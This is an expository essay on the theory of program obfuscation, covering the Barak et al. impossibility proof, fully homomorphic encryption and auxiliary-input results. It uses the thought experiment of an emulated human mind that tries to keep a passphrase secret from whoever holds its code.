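# Program obfuscation, its limits, and whether a mind can be hidden from whoever holds its code

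## What would it mean to hide a mind from someone who holds its code?

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody can understand it by reading it. Programmers have long used rough forms of it to protect software from copying and reverse engineering, but the theory is more recent. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined obfuscation precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* and proved that no method can turn every program into a perfect black box. The proof does not rule out weaker forms of obfuscation, and cryptographers have since built one that relies on well-studied assumptions.

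These results concern software in general. They also bear on whether a mind that existed as software could keep anything to itself. Such a mind would be a program together with a state, that is, everything the program has stored up to now. It would take inputs and give outputs. Whoever ran it would have all of this on a machine of their own, and could pause it, copy it, read any number in its memory, or change that number and start it again. From here on, *the holder* is whoever has a program's code and can run, copy and alter it. (Somebody who owns a sealed chip, and cannot read the code inside, is not a holder in this sense.)

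Suppose a program reproduces the workings of one particular human brain closely enough to talk and remember as that person did. Nobody has built such a program, and the argument does not depend on how one would be built. The emulated person converses by text. She remembers a diary she kept for years and sometimes mentions parts of it. She also knows a passphrase of 128 random bits, which she never repeats to anyone but recognises when somebody types it. A machine that tried a trillion passphrases a second would need around ten billion billion years to try all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possibilities. But the holder need not guess blindly, because the holder has her code and present state, and both the diary and the passphrase must be somewhere in them for her to remember them. Can anything stop the holder from extracting them?

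### The terms of the question

Cryptographers describe programs in two ways. A *Turing machine* is the textbook model of a general computer and accepts inputs of any length. A *circuit* is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a fixed number of input and output bits. A program that emulates a mind could be converted into a circuit with little overhead. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* gives the usual bound, which is that a computation of T steps on a Turing machine fits into a circuit of fewer than k · T · log T gates, for some small constant k. A circuit for the emulated person could contain her state as of some fixed day, take as input everything anyone has typed to her since (up to some maximum length), and return her next reply. Any random numbers the emulation needs can be part of the input.

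A program's *function* is the complete table of its outputs for every possible input. For the emulated person, the table has one row for every possible conversation. Two programs can have the same function but work in completely different ways. One might simulate a brain while the other looks up replies in the table. A table has no workings to hide, and Barak and colleagues remark that a full printout of a circuit's table would count as an obfuscation of the circuit if size did not matter. But size does matter, and even for conversations of only 100 characters, at 8 bits each, the table would have 2^800 rows, a number with 241 digits.

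*Black-box access* to a program is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the code. A stranger who writes to the emulated person is in roughly this position. The holder can also submit inputs and see outputs, and the central question is what more the holder can learn from having the code.

Hardly any cryptography withstands an attacker with unlimited time, who could try all 2^128 passphrases. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which introduced public-key cryptography, therefore distinguished unconditional security, which no amount of computing can break, from computational security, which would take a finite but impossibly large amount of computing to break. Modern definitions make computational security exact. Let n be the length of the key. An attacker is *efficient* if its running time grows at most polynomially with n (it may toss coins along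 the way). A probability is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. So 2^−n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not, even though at n = 128 the latter is already less than one in 10^21. This definition is convenient because an efficient attacker who repeats an attack with a negligible chance of success, as often as the running time allows, still has a negligible chance. But it only describes a trend as n grows, so it does not by itself establish whether 128 bits are enough.

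With a *one-way function* f, anyone can quickly compute f(x) from x, but for almost every y in the function's range, no efficient method finds any x with f(x) = y. Diffie and Hellman illustrate its use with computer passwords, a technique they credit to Roger Needham. The computer stores f(password) instead of the password. When a user logs in, it applies f to what they typed and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals the password file gets nothing that works as a password, because the computer would apply f to the stolen value and get no match.

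The same technique could protect the passphrase. Suppose somebody edited the emulated person so that her memory held f(passphrase) instead of the passphrase itself. She would still recognise the passphrase when she saw it, but she could no longer recite it, even to herself. A holder who read her entire memory would find f(passphrase) but could not work back to the passphrase. The passphrase would have to be random, because the holder could apply f to guesses and would find the name of a childhood pet within seconds. The technique would not work for the diary, which she has to be able to recall.

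Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers rely on problems that have so far resisted attack, and their estimates of how hard those problems are can change. Diffie and Hellman's candidate was to raise a fixed number to a secret power and keep the remainder after division by a prime. Recovering the power means computing a discrete logarithm. In 1976 they estimated that with a 200-bit prime the user would need at most 400 multiplications and the attacker about 10^30 operations. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) wrote that the prime had to be about 1,000 bits long for an attack to take some 10^30 operations, because better algorithms for the logarithm had appeared. The function remained a candidate, but a 200-bit prime gave far less protection than they had estimated in 1976.

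The last concept is the *pseudorandom function*, a function that a short secret key picks out of a large family. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no efficient attacker who has only black-box access can tell its answers from a table filled in by coin tosses. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. It is the extreme case here because anyone holding the code, which contains the key, can predict every answer, while seeing a thousand answers from outside doesn't help predict the next.

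### Three kinds of protection

The most familiar way to protect a program is to encrypt its file with a standard cipher such as AES, but a processor cannot run the program while it is encrypted. IEEE's *What Is Homomorphic Encryption?* notes a similar limit for data, which a server has to gain access to before it can analyse it. An emulated person is likewise safe from a thief while her file is encrypted, but she cannot run. Somebody has to decrypt her to run her, and that person then has a complete, unencrypted copy.

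*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) lets anyone who holds encrypted data compute any function of it without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, so they learn neither the data nor the result. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first workable scheme in 2009. Gentry compares it to a jeweller who locks her gold in a glovebox and has her workers assemble a ring through the gloves. Only she can unlock the box and take the ring out. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the workers can see what is in the box, whereas someone computing under FHE can't see the data.

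A simple scheme that Gentry uses as a first step shows how such a thing is possible at all. The key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit, pick a small random number that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and add a random multiple of p. To decrypt, find the distance to the nearest multiple of p and check whether it is even or odd. With a toy key of p = 1001:

- 20,023, which is 20 × 1001 + 3, encrypts 1.
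- 31,035, which is 31 × 1001 + 4, encrypts 0.
- Their sum, 51,058, lies 7 above a multiple of 1001. Seven is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, which is 1 + 0.
- Their product lies 12 above a multiple of 1001. Twelve is even, so the product decrypts to 0, which is 1 × 0.

Someone who does not know p can still add and multiply the hidden bits. These two operations are enough to compute any circuit, since AND(x, y) is xy, NOT(x) is 1 − x, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. The small remainders grow with every operation and would eventually make decryption fail, so FHE schemes include a step called bootstrapping, which shrinks them before that happens.

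Gentry notes that one can encrypt the description of the function as well as the data. Applied to an emulated person, this gives what we can call an *encrypted mind*. Her program, her state, the words that reach her and her replies are all encrypted. Without the key, the holder can run her for a century but can't read her diary, her replies or anything else she writes.

FHE is very slow, and part of the slowdown is unavoidable. Gentry notes that a computation under FHE cannot skip any of its encrypted input, because skipping a part would reveal that it was irrelevant. If someone asks the emulated person about the weather, the computation still has to go through the whole diary. According to *WHET* (2026), a paper on hardware for FHE, an image-processing neural network that runs in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor can take 1,447 seconds under FHE, over 30,000 times as long.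 *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports passing an encrypted text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) once through a language model of about 8 billion parameters. This took 366.4 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for the earlier method used as a comparison. But only the text and what the model computed from it were encrypted, while the model's parameters sat unencrypted on the server. An encrypted mind would have to hide the counterpart of those parameters too, which would take more computation.

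Obfuscation, by contrast, aims to produce code that anybody can run, with answers that anybody can read, while hiding how the code works. An *obfuscated mind* would chat with the holder of her code in plain English, but the holder could not understand the code. The holder needs no key to read her replies and so learns anything she reveals in conversation, but the passphrase, which she never repeats, might be safe.

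Ideal obfuscation is a demanding requirement, as Barak and colleagues show by listing what it would let cryptographers build. One example is homomorphic encryption. The owner of a key could write a small program that contains the decryption key, decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result, and then publish an obfuscated version. Anyone could then compute on encrypted bits while the key stayed hidden inside the code. Another example is public-key encryption. The owner of an ordinary cipher's single secret key could publish an obfuscated version of the program that encrypts under that key. Anyone could then encrypt messages that only the key's owner could read.

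### The one-way compiler

The idea came up in work on public-key encryption. Diffie and Hellman wanted a cipher with a public procedure E for encrypting and a secret procedure D for decrypting, where nobody could feasibly work out D from E. In 1976 they had no practical example, only an illustration using matrices. Encrypting a message of n bits takes about n² operations and inverting the matrix takes about n³, so the attacker works at most n times as hard as the user, which is far too small a margin.

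They then noted that, as every programmer knows, it is hard to work out what somebody else's machine-language program does. If whoever wrote E padded it with needless variables and statements, they thought, finding its inverse might become very hard. This would require "a one-way compiler", which would translate a readable program into an incomprehensible one by a process that was feasible to carry out but infeasible to reverse. They judged that such compilers might be possible, since the resulting program could be large and slow without harm to this application.

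Their one condition was that E be complicated enough that nobody could identify it from pairs of inputs and outputs. The same holds for a mind. If a few conversations were enough to work out everything a program would ever reply, no rewriting of its code could keep that secret.

Diffie and Hellman offered no proof, only the common experience that code is hard to read. Barak and colleagues agree, writing that total unintelligibility is the natural state of programs and that programmers have to work to keep them out of it. An emulated brain would presumably be an extreme case, because nobody wrote it for a reader and the passphrase would be a pattern spread across a very large number of simulated connections.

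Theory seemed to support the same conclusion. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. Circuits always stop, but nobody knows an efficient general method for deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1, a problem called satisfiability. "Is there anything I could type that would make her give up the passphrase?" is a question of this sort, and a holder with the complete circuit might have no better method than trying one sentence after another. One might conclude that running a program is the only useful thing one can do with it, in which case having the emulated person's code would be no more useful than being able to write to her.

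But the hardness results do not justify that step. They show that no single method (or, for satisfiability, no known efficient one) answers the question for every program. A particular program's secrets may still be easy to find, as they would be if the passphrase were stored in memory as plain text. The results also do not establish whether some procedure can turn an easy program into a hard one with the same function, which is an obfuscator's job. In 2001 Barak and colleagues called the idea an over-generalization, and in the full version of their paper, from 2010, they called it "highly speculative".

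## Why can no method turn every program into a black box?

If code were good for nothing except running it, an obfuscator could leave the holder no better off than a stranger who only exchanges messages with the program. Barak and colleagues turned this idea into a definition and then proved that no obfuscator can satisfy it for every program. In their definition, an obfuscator is a procedure O that takes a program P, possibly tosses some coins, and returns a new program O(P). It achieves *virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation* if three things hold for every P:

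1. O(P) has the same function as P.
2. O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
3. Any bit that an efficient procedure can work out from O(P), another efficient procedure can work out from black-box access to P.

Returning P unchanged would meet the first two conditions, so only the last one protects anything. The limit on size and speed rules out a full table of outputs but still allows large increases. If the polynomial is cubic, the obfuscator may turn a circuit of a million gates into one of 10^18 gates, and the impossibility proof covers even obfuscators that do this.

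To make the last condition exact, let A be any efficient procedure that reads O(P) and outputs a single bit. A stands for whatever the holder might do with the code. For every such A there must be an efficient procedure S, called the *simulator*, and a negligible function α, such that for every program P

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|).

|P| is the size of P, and S^P means that S can submit inputs to P and see the outputs, but not the code. The string 1^|P| consists of |P| ones and gives S the program's size. So S has to output 1 almost exactly as often as A does. In the case of the emulated person, A might output its guess at the first bit of her passphrase. S would be a stranger who can only write to her and read her replies, but must guess that bit as well as A does.

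S may depend on A, but the same S has to work for every P. If we could choose S after seeing P, the condition would always hold, because we could pick an S with the answer built in.

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) illustrates what such a definition should and should not protect. Suppose a program outputs your credit card number when somebody types 0. No obfuscation can hide the number, and the definition doesn't count this as a leak, since the simulator can also enter 0. If the number appears only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the obfuscated version should not reveal it. The difficult cases in between are secrets that affect the program's outputs, but only on inputs that nobody would find by trying. The passphrase is such a secret, and the impossibility proof relies on others like it.

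Someone who has a Turing machine's code can see how long it takes to answer, but someone who can only query it might not be able to. Barak and colleagues therefore let the simulator set a step limit for each query and be told whether the machine finished in time. Circuits don't need this rule, because a circuit of a given size always does the same amount of work.

Restricting A's output to a single bit makes the definition weak, so proving that nothing can satisfy it also rules out stronger definitions. If A could output longer strings, the proof would take a few lines. As Zhandry (2016) points out in *Notes for Lecture 2*, A could output O(P), which is a program of reasonable size with P's function, and someone with only black-box access can't in general produce one. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation* give an example that needs no unproven assumption. Let P output 1 on one secret input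 x and 0 on all others. The simulator will almost certainly never query x, so it has to produce the same kind of string as it would if P always output 0. But anyone who knows x can tell an obfuscation of P from an obfuscation of the all-zero program by running it on x.

This attack is rather trivial, because the holder can copy out O(P) without learning anything about it. If A can output only one bit, it could try reporting a bit of the code, but Zhandry notes that an obfuscator could plausibly make each individual bit of O(P) equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the attack has to use the code as a whole.

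### Running one program on another

Pick two secret strings a and b at random, each k bits long. The program C outputs b if its input is a, and k zeros otherwise:

C(x) = b if x = a, and 00…0 if not.

This is a *point function*, a program that responds to one secret input and ignores all others, as a password check does. A second program, D, contains the same two secrets but takes another program as its input:

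D(x) = 1 if x is a program that outputs b on input a, and 0 if not.

D takes another program as input, as compilers and virus scanners routinely do. This is possible because a program is a string of bits.

Suppose someone holds O(C) and O(D) but can't understand either. They can still run O(D) with O(C) as its input. Since O(D) computes the same function as D, it checks whether O(C) outputs b on input a. O(C) does output b, because it computes the same function as C, so O(D) always returns 1, however thoroughly O has scrambled both programs.

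That answer is informative only if another program would give a different one. Let Z be a program that outputs k zeros on every input, and suppose the holder has either O(C) or O(Z) and wants to know which. Running O(D) on O(Z) gives 0 unless b is itself k zeros, which has probability 2^−k. The holder can therefore find out which program they have by running O(D) on it once.

The simulator has to answer the same question by submitting inputs and reading outputs. C and Z differ only on input a, so it could tell them apart by submitting a, but it has no better way to find a than guessing. D doesn't help either, because any program the simulator submits to it outputs one particular value on input a (or never finishes), and the chance that this value is b is at most 2^−k. Unless the simulator is extremely lucky, every answer it gets from either program is zero.

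The holder of the code succeeds every time with one run. If k = 128 and the simulator uses 2^60 queries to guess a, which would take about 13 days at a trillion queries a second, its chance of success is 2^60/2^128 = 2^−68, or about one in 3 × 10^20. Block (2026), in *Lecture 19*, considers a single program in which a query can succeed either by being a or by being a program that outputs b on a. The lecture bounds the chance of success in q queries by 2q/2^k, which here is 2^−67, or about one in 1.5 × 10^20.

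D as described above would never answer if the program it received ran forever on input a. Barak and colleagues therefore have D run the program for a fixed, polynomial number of steps and answer 0 if it hasn't finished by then. The limit must be long enough for the obfuscated version of C to finish. They let C take 10 · k steps on an input of k bits, so the obfuscated version takes at most p(10 · k) steps, where p is the polynomial from the definition, and D can use that number as its limit. The argument doesn't cover an obfuscator that could slow programs down without bound.

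So far the holder has had two programs, whereas the definition is about one. Joining them is easy. Let F be a program that takes one extra bit at the start of its input and uses it as a switch:

F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x).

The holder of O(F) makes two copies of it. They fix the switch at 0 in one copy, so that it computes C, and at 1 in the other, so that it computes D. Then they run the D copy on the C copy. Nothing changes for the simulator, because each query to F is a query to C or to D.

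Let G be the same program with Z in place of C. The attack always outputs 1 on O(F), but on O(G) it outputs 1 with probability 2^−k. VBB obfuscation would require a simulator that matches both probabilities, but a simulator can hardly distinguish F from G, so it must output 1 about equally often on both. Because the secrets a and b are random, this shows that the simulator fails on average. It must then fail for some particular a and b, which is enough because the definition covers every program. So no VBB obfuscator for all Turing machines exists.

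Block and the notes *Program Obfuscation* merge the two programs more tightly and add a third secret, c. Their program P outputs b on input a, outputs c on any program that maps a to b, and otherwise gives a fixed, uninformative answer. P maps a to b, and so does its obfuscated version O(P), so anyone who holds O(P) can run it on its own code and read off c. Zhandry explains that the simulator can't do this because, although it can submit any program to P, it has no program with P's function to submit.

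### Circuits that are too large for their own input

Ruling out an obfuscator for Turing machines still left open whether one could exist for circuits, which are, if anything, easier to obfuscate. Anyone with an obfuscator for Turing machines could wrap a circuit in a Turing machine that emulates it, obfuscate the machine and convert the result back into a circuit. But an obfuscator for circuits does not imply one for Turing machines.

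The attack requires D to take in the whole code of the other program, but a circuit has a fixed number of input bits. If C and D are separate circuits, D can be built with enough input bits to hold O(C), because the polynomial p limits how large O(C) can get. This approach fails once C and D are joined into F. When the holder splits O(F) by fixing the switch, both copies are as large as O(F). A circuit normally has more gates than inputs, so the copy that acts as C can't fit into the input of the copy that acts as D. Widening D's input makes F larger, which makes O(F) larger too.

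Barak and colleagues get round this by redesigning D so that it never has to take in C as a whole. The holder passes C through it one gate at a time. The new D contains a, b and the key of a cipher that encrypts single bits, and it has three parts, again selected by a switch:

- An encoder, which returns an encryption of any bit of a that one asks for.
- A combiner, which takes two encrypted bits and the name of an operation such as AND, decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the result in encrypted form.
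- A checker, which takes k encrypted bits and returns a if they decrypt to b, and zeros if they don't.

Suppose the first gate in the holder's copy of C computes the AND of input bits 3 and 7. The holder gets the encrypted third and seventh bits of a from the encoder, gives them to the combiner with the instruction AND, and receives an encryption of that gate's output. They repeat this for each gate until they have an encryption of C(a), which is b. They give this to the checker, which returns a, and then run their copy of C on a. If the output is not all zeros, they have an obfuscation of C rather than Z.

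For a copy of C with a million gates and k = 128, this takes 128 requests to the encoder, a million to the combiner and one to the checker. In the cipher that Barak and colleagues suggest, each encrypted bit is 129 bits long. The longest input D has to accept is therefore 128 encrypted bits, or about 16,500 bits in total, no matter how large O(F) is.

The combiner can compute on encrypted bits, as in homomorphic encryption, but the cipher is an ordinary one and the combiner can do this because it contains the secret key. To encrypt a bit, the cipher picks a random string r, applies a pseudorandom function with the secret key to r, and masks the message bit with the resulting bit. A circuit can't generate randomness, so D derives r from its input with a second pseudorandom function. The holder can use D as it stands without extracting the key, and the same is true of every program with D's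 function.

The simulator can also use the encoder, the combiner and the checker, but they don't help it. It can get encryptions of all the bits of *a* and apply any circuit of its own to them, but it needs a circuit for C and doesn't have one. It can submit inputs to C, but C responds only to the unencrypted *a*, which the simulator doesn't have.

Turning this into a proof takes three steps. The first is to ignore the checker, which will almost certainly return only zeros to the simulator because b is random and nothing else in D depends on it. The second is to replace everything the combiner returns with encryptions of 0, and the third is to do the same to the encrypted bits of a. If either replacement noticeably changed the simulator's behavior, the simulator could be used to attack the cipher. After both replacements, nothing the simulator receives depends on a, so it can only guess.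 This argument requires a cipher that withstands an attacker who can have encrypted messages of their choice decrypted until they receive the one they want to break. The cipher described above does so if the pseudorandom function is secure.

Later presentations shorten the construction by using fully homomorphic encryption. In Zhandry's version, the program hands out an encryption of *a*, the holder applies *C* to it without further help and returns the encrypted result, and the program then reveals a secret. *Program Obfuscation* says that Turing machines can "eat themselves" and that homomorphic encryption allows circuits to do the same.

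### Why the result needs no assumption

The proof for Turing machines needs no unproven assumptions. The proof for circuits needs a secure cipher. Such ciphers exist if and only if one-way functions do, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The result for circuits is still unconditional for efficient obfuscators, because an efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

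An efficient VBB obfuscator O would give us a one-way function. Let C be a point function that outputs the bit b on input a and 0 on every other input, and let f(a, b, r) be the code that O produces from C using coin tosses r. Since O is efficient, f is quick to compute. Anyone who could invert f could take the obfuscated code, find some a, b and r that produce it, and so learn b. The same code can't come from both values of b, because the program outputs 0 on every input if b = 0, but outputs 1 on input a if b = 1. Someone who can only run the program, and hasn't found a, can do no better than guess b at random. VBB obfuscation guarantees that having the code gives no advantage over running the program, so nobody can efficiently invert f.

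No efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits can exist, whether or not one-way functions do. If one-way functions exist, the construction with the encoder, combiner and checker rules out every VBB obfuscator for all circuits, efficient or not. If they don't exist, an efficient obfuscator can't exist either, because it would give us a one-way function.

This argument works only if O is efficient. If O took a trillion years to run, f would take as long to compute and would not count as a one-way function. The result for circuit obfuscators with unlimited computing time therefore still assumes that one-way functions exist. Zhandry calls this assumption "very minimal", and without one-way functions there would be no secure ciphers of the usual kind and no way to store the emulated person's passphrase as f(passphrase).

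### Recovering the source code

The attack on F and G reveals only the string a and which of two programs the holder has. Barak and colleagues show that, with one addition to the construction, the holder can recover everything.

A third program, V, acts as a vault. On input a, it outputs the complete code of D and a new random k-bit string g, and on every other input it outputs zeros. Let H be the program that combines C, D and V, with a switch to choose between them. Anyone with a program that computes the same function as H can recover H's original source code, bit for bit. They make three copies of the program and fix the switch in each, so that one acts as C, one as D and one as V. They use the D copy and the C copy to find a as before, then run the C copy on a to get b and the V copy on a to get the code of D and the string g. These are all the ingredients they need to write out H's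 source code. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the running time of the program they started from.

A simulator that can only query H learns essentially nothing about it. Given either g or a random string, the simulator could do only negligibly better than guessing at telling which it was given. Barak and colleagues call H *unlearnable* from black-box access, but anyone can reverse-engineer it completely from any program that does the same thing. They call a family of such programs *unobfuscatable*.

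Unlimited computing time does not help the obfuscator, because the attack works on every program that computes H's function. It does not depend on how O works or on any trace O leaves in the code. Even if an obfuscator could search every program of a given size, it would not find one that computes H's function and resists the attack.

The obfuscator also fails if it knows in advance which attack the holder will use, if it has to protect only a single bit chosen beforehand, such as the first bit of g, or if it has to succeed on only some non-negligible fraction of the programs in the family. The paper extends the result to obfuscators that make occasional errors and to very shallow circuits.

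The attack works on any program that computes the same function as H, so it can recover only what that function determines. If whoever wrote H had left a credit card number in a comment, the holder would recover H without the comment. VBB obfuscation fails on H because the function contains secrets that outside queries don't reveal.

### What the holder has that a stranger lacks

Barak and colleagues trace all their impossibility proofs to one fact. A program is "a succinct description of the function", and one can compute on this description or give it to other programs. At k = 128, the table for C has 2^128 rows. A stranger can see only one row at a time and has almost no chance of finding row a. The holder has the whole table in the form of code short enough to give to D, which can look up row a without the holder knowing which row that is.

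The difference disappears when a stranger can also obtain such a description. If a program multiplies its input by a secret number, for example, anyone can submit 1, read off the number and write an equivalent program. Such a function is trivial to obfuscate under the definition, because the obfuscator can output that same equivalent program, which contains nothing the stranger couldn't have worked out.

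The attack also shows why the older intuition about unreadable code was wrong. H meets Diffie and Hellman's condition for a one-way compiler, since nobody can identify it from its inputs and outputs. But the attack works however hard H's code is to understand, because the holder only has to run the code, split it into copies and feed its gates to D.

Barak and colleagues conclude that the virtual black box is "inherently flawed" as a standard for general-purpose obfuscators. They note that the standard, though impossible to meet for every program, is already too weak for most of the uses people had in mind for obfuscation. They also concede that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived". C on its own is a password check, and it becomes vulnerable only because F also contains D, whose sole purpose is to recognise programs that behave like C. The proof rules out a method that works for every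 program, but it does not show that any program people want to hide contains something like D.

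## Does the impossibility apply to the kind of program a mind would be?

Barak and colleagues designed F and H to defeat obfuscators. Nobody would design an emulated person that way, but she might still have the features that make F and H impossible to obfuscate.

For the impossibility argument to apply, a program must respond in a special way to a secret input, as C does to a. The emulated person does this, because she recognises her passphrase. The program must also be able to take any other program, test whether that program responds to the same secret, and reply in a way that depends on the result, as D does.

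Taking programs as input does not by itself make a program impossible to obfuscate. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, but it contains no secrets and anyone can write one, so it is trivial to obfuscate. The emulated person could work through a short program with pencil and paper, but that would make her no more vulnerable than an interpreter. She would act like D only if she ran the program on her own secret.

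She might do that naturally. Suppose the holder gives her a program and asks whether it is a copy of her. She could type in her passphrase, see whether the program reacts to it, and report the result. A stranger can't find that out without the phrase or a program that reacts to it. The phrase would stay secret unless she told it to anyone whose program passed the test, as D's checker hands out the value a. If she is a circuit, her own code is too long for her to take in at once, so the holder would have to use the gate-by-gate method. She would encrypt the bits of her passphrase and combine encrypted bits on request, perhaps billions of times.

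She can remember a passphrase without behaving like this, so we can expect that she doesn't contain anything like D. We can't prove it, because nobody can check her replies to every possible conversation.

### Weaker demands that also fail

Barak and colleagues rule out most hopes that a mind could be obfuscated because it belongs to some simpler class of programs. They consider circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, much like the neurons in early mathematical models of the brain. Some of these circuits are unobfuscatable even if the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. This result assumes that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

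The proof is short because most of the computation in the original counterexample consists of evaluating pseudorandom functions. Naor and Reingold had already shown that a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can compute these, and the rest of the counterexample needs no more. A class of circuits too weak to contain the counterexample would therefore also be too weak for much of cryptography. The proof doesn't rule out obfuscating circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, but these can't even compute whether most of their inputs are 1. Many neural networks may still be easy to obfuscate, but a proof that some network can be hidden would have to use more than the fact that it is a neural network. Barak and colleagues suggest that restricting what a program does may be more promising than restricting its computing power.

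An obfuscated copy of the emulated person would not have to be exact either. Few people would object if she chose a different word once in a billion conversations. But being right on most inputs is not enough. A program that treats her passphrase like any other text replies correctly to all but a tiny fraction of possible messages, yet it has lost the memory we wanted to protect. Barak and colleagues give the example of a signature verifier, which a program that rejects everything would approximate very well. They therefore require the obfuscated program to be right on each input separately with probability at least 1 − ε, taken over only the obfuscator's coin tosses.

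An obfuscator with this much freedom can defeat the attack on circuits. The encrypted bits that the holder sends to the combiner depend on the gates in their copy of C. The obfuscator could pick one of very many versions of C at random, find a request that the attack makes only for that version, and have the combiner answer that request wrongly. Each input would still almost always get the right answer, but the attack would fail every time.

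Barak and colleagues repair the attack by adding a random string to each request, so that the combiner returns a freshly randomised encryption. Each request then depends on C's gates only through the two hidden bits and the operation. That leaves 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possibilities, so each request goes wrong with probability at most 64ε. If C has a million gates and ε is 10^−10, errors in the combiner spoil the attack at most about 0.6% of the time. In 2010 they did not know whether the impossibility also covers obfuscators that only have to be right on most inputs from some fixed distribution, which for a mind might be ordinary conversations.

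Another way to answer the charge that the counterexample is contrived is to build it into something useful, as Barak and colleagues do with digital signatures. They take any secure signature scheme, with secret key s, and one of the programs H, with its hidden random string g. The new signature on a message combines the ordinary signature, H's output on the message, and s masked with g. Someone who only sees signatures can't remove the mask, because outside queries to H reveal nothing useful about g. But anyone who holds a program that produces these signatures can use it to run H, recover H's source code along with g, and then unmask s. Barak and colleagues also build encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions with the same weakness.

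These schemes are contrived too, since the extra parts serve only to defeat obfuscation. They rule out a general guarantee that obfuscation will protect the key inside any secure program. If the emulated person had a signing key in her memory, the security of the signature scheme alone would not show that an obfuscated copy of her kept the key safe.

The counterexample also leaves open a conjecture about circuits, suggested by Rice's theorem. The conjecture is that if an efficient method can answer a yes-or-no question about a circuit's function for every circuit by reading the code, then an efficient method can also answer it for every circuit just by running it. Barak and colleagues could not settle this. They refute only a version in which the method may assume that the circuit comes from a restricted set, because their attack works only on programs that have the function of some H. The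 attacker's advantage in their example therefore depends partly on knowing in advance what kind of program it is. Someone who holds a mind's code would usually know this, and might know much more.

### What else the holder knows

Under the VBB definition, the attacker has only the obfuscated program. Someone who held the emulated person's code might also have her old letters, logs of her conversations, or a second copy made a week later. Cryptographers call such extra information *auxiliary input*. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that the attacker has auxiliary input in essentially every use of obfuscation they could imagine.

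In one of their examples, Alice wants her assistant Bob to read her encrypted mail about travel. She gives him an obfuscated program that decrypts a message and shows it only if the subject is travel. The next month she gives him another one for mail about recruiting. Both programs contain her secret key, so each has to stay secure against someone who also has the other. Two obfuscated copies of the emulated person, made a week apart, would both contain that person's passphrase and raise the same problem.

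The stronger definition gives both the attack A and its simulator S an extra string z, which may depend on the program. The same S must do almost as well as A for every program and every z of polynomial length. If z contains the passphrase, the obfuscator does not fail on that account, since S can read z too. The obfuscator fails if some z helps someone who has the code but not someone without it.

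Such a z exists for any family of programs with high pseudo-entropy. A random source has *min-entropy* at least p if none of its outcomes has a probability above 2^−p. Pseudo-entropy concerns a program picked at random from a family, such as a cipher with each of its possible keys. The family has *pseudo-entropy* at least p if there is a fixed list of inputs, of polynomial length, for which nobody can efficiently tell from outside whether the program's answers on the list have been replaced by random answers with min-entropy at least p. The family's pseudo-entropy is *high* if such a list exists for every polynomial p, though a larger p may need a longer list.

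Pseudorandom functions have high pseudo-entropy because all their answers look random. Goldwasser and Kalai show that every secure encryption scheme and every secure randomized signature scheme also has high pseudo-entropy if a secret pseudorandom function supplies its randomness.

To someone without the code, the answers of such a program look impossible to compress. There are 2^m programs of m bits. If the answers on the list had m + 128 bits of min-entropy, the chance that at least one of those programs produced them all would be at most 2^m × 2^−(m+128) = 2^−128. But the real answers do come from a short program, which the holder has.

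### A checker that accepts only short programs

Goldwasser and Kalai use this difference in an attack that relies on a checking program. Let m be the size of the obfuscated program in bits. The checker contains the list of inputs, the correct answers and a secret bit b. It accepts any program of at most m bits, runs it on the whole list, and returns b if every answer is correct. The holder submits the obfuscated program and gets b.

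A stranger can get all the correct answers by querying the original program. But they need a program of at most m bits that produces these answers, and one that stored them all would be too long. If a stranger could efficiently find a short enough program, they could also distinguish the real answers from random ones, because no program that short is likely to exist for random answers.

The attack also requires that b be unreadable from the checker's code, so Goldwasser and Kalai have to assume that the checker can be obfuscated. They therefore prove that either checkers of this type cannot be obfuscated against auxiliary input, or no family with high pseudo-entropy can.

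*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) replaces the obfuscated checker with *witness encryption*, which locks a message with a puzzle instead of a key. Anyone who has a solution can read the message, and if the puzzle has no solution, no efficient attacker can read it. Here the message is b, and the puzzle is to find a program of at most m bits that gives the listed answers. The obfuscated program is a solution, so anyone who has it can read b.

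A stranger can't read b noticeably more often than by guessing. Suppose we replace the program's answers on the list, both in the puzzle and in what the stranger sees, with random answers of sufficient min-entropy. The puzzle then almost certainly has no solution, so witness encryption hides b and the stranger can only guess. The stranger can't do noticeably better with the real answers, because we could then use the difference in their success rate to detect the replacement.

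The bit b can be anything about the program that a stranger can't learn from outside. If the emulated person belonged to a family with high pseudo-entropy, b could be the first bit of her passphrase. This is less alarming than it sounds, because whoever prepared the encrypted bit must already have known it. The argument now needs a contrived auxiliary input instead of a contrived program.

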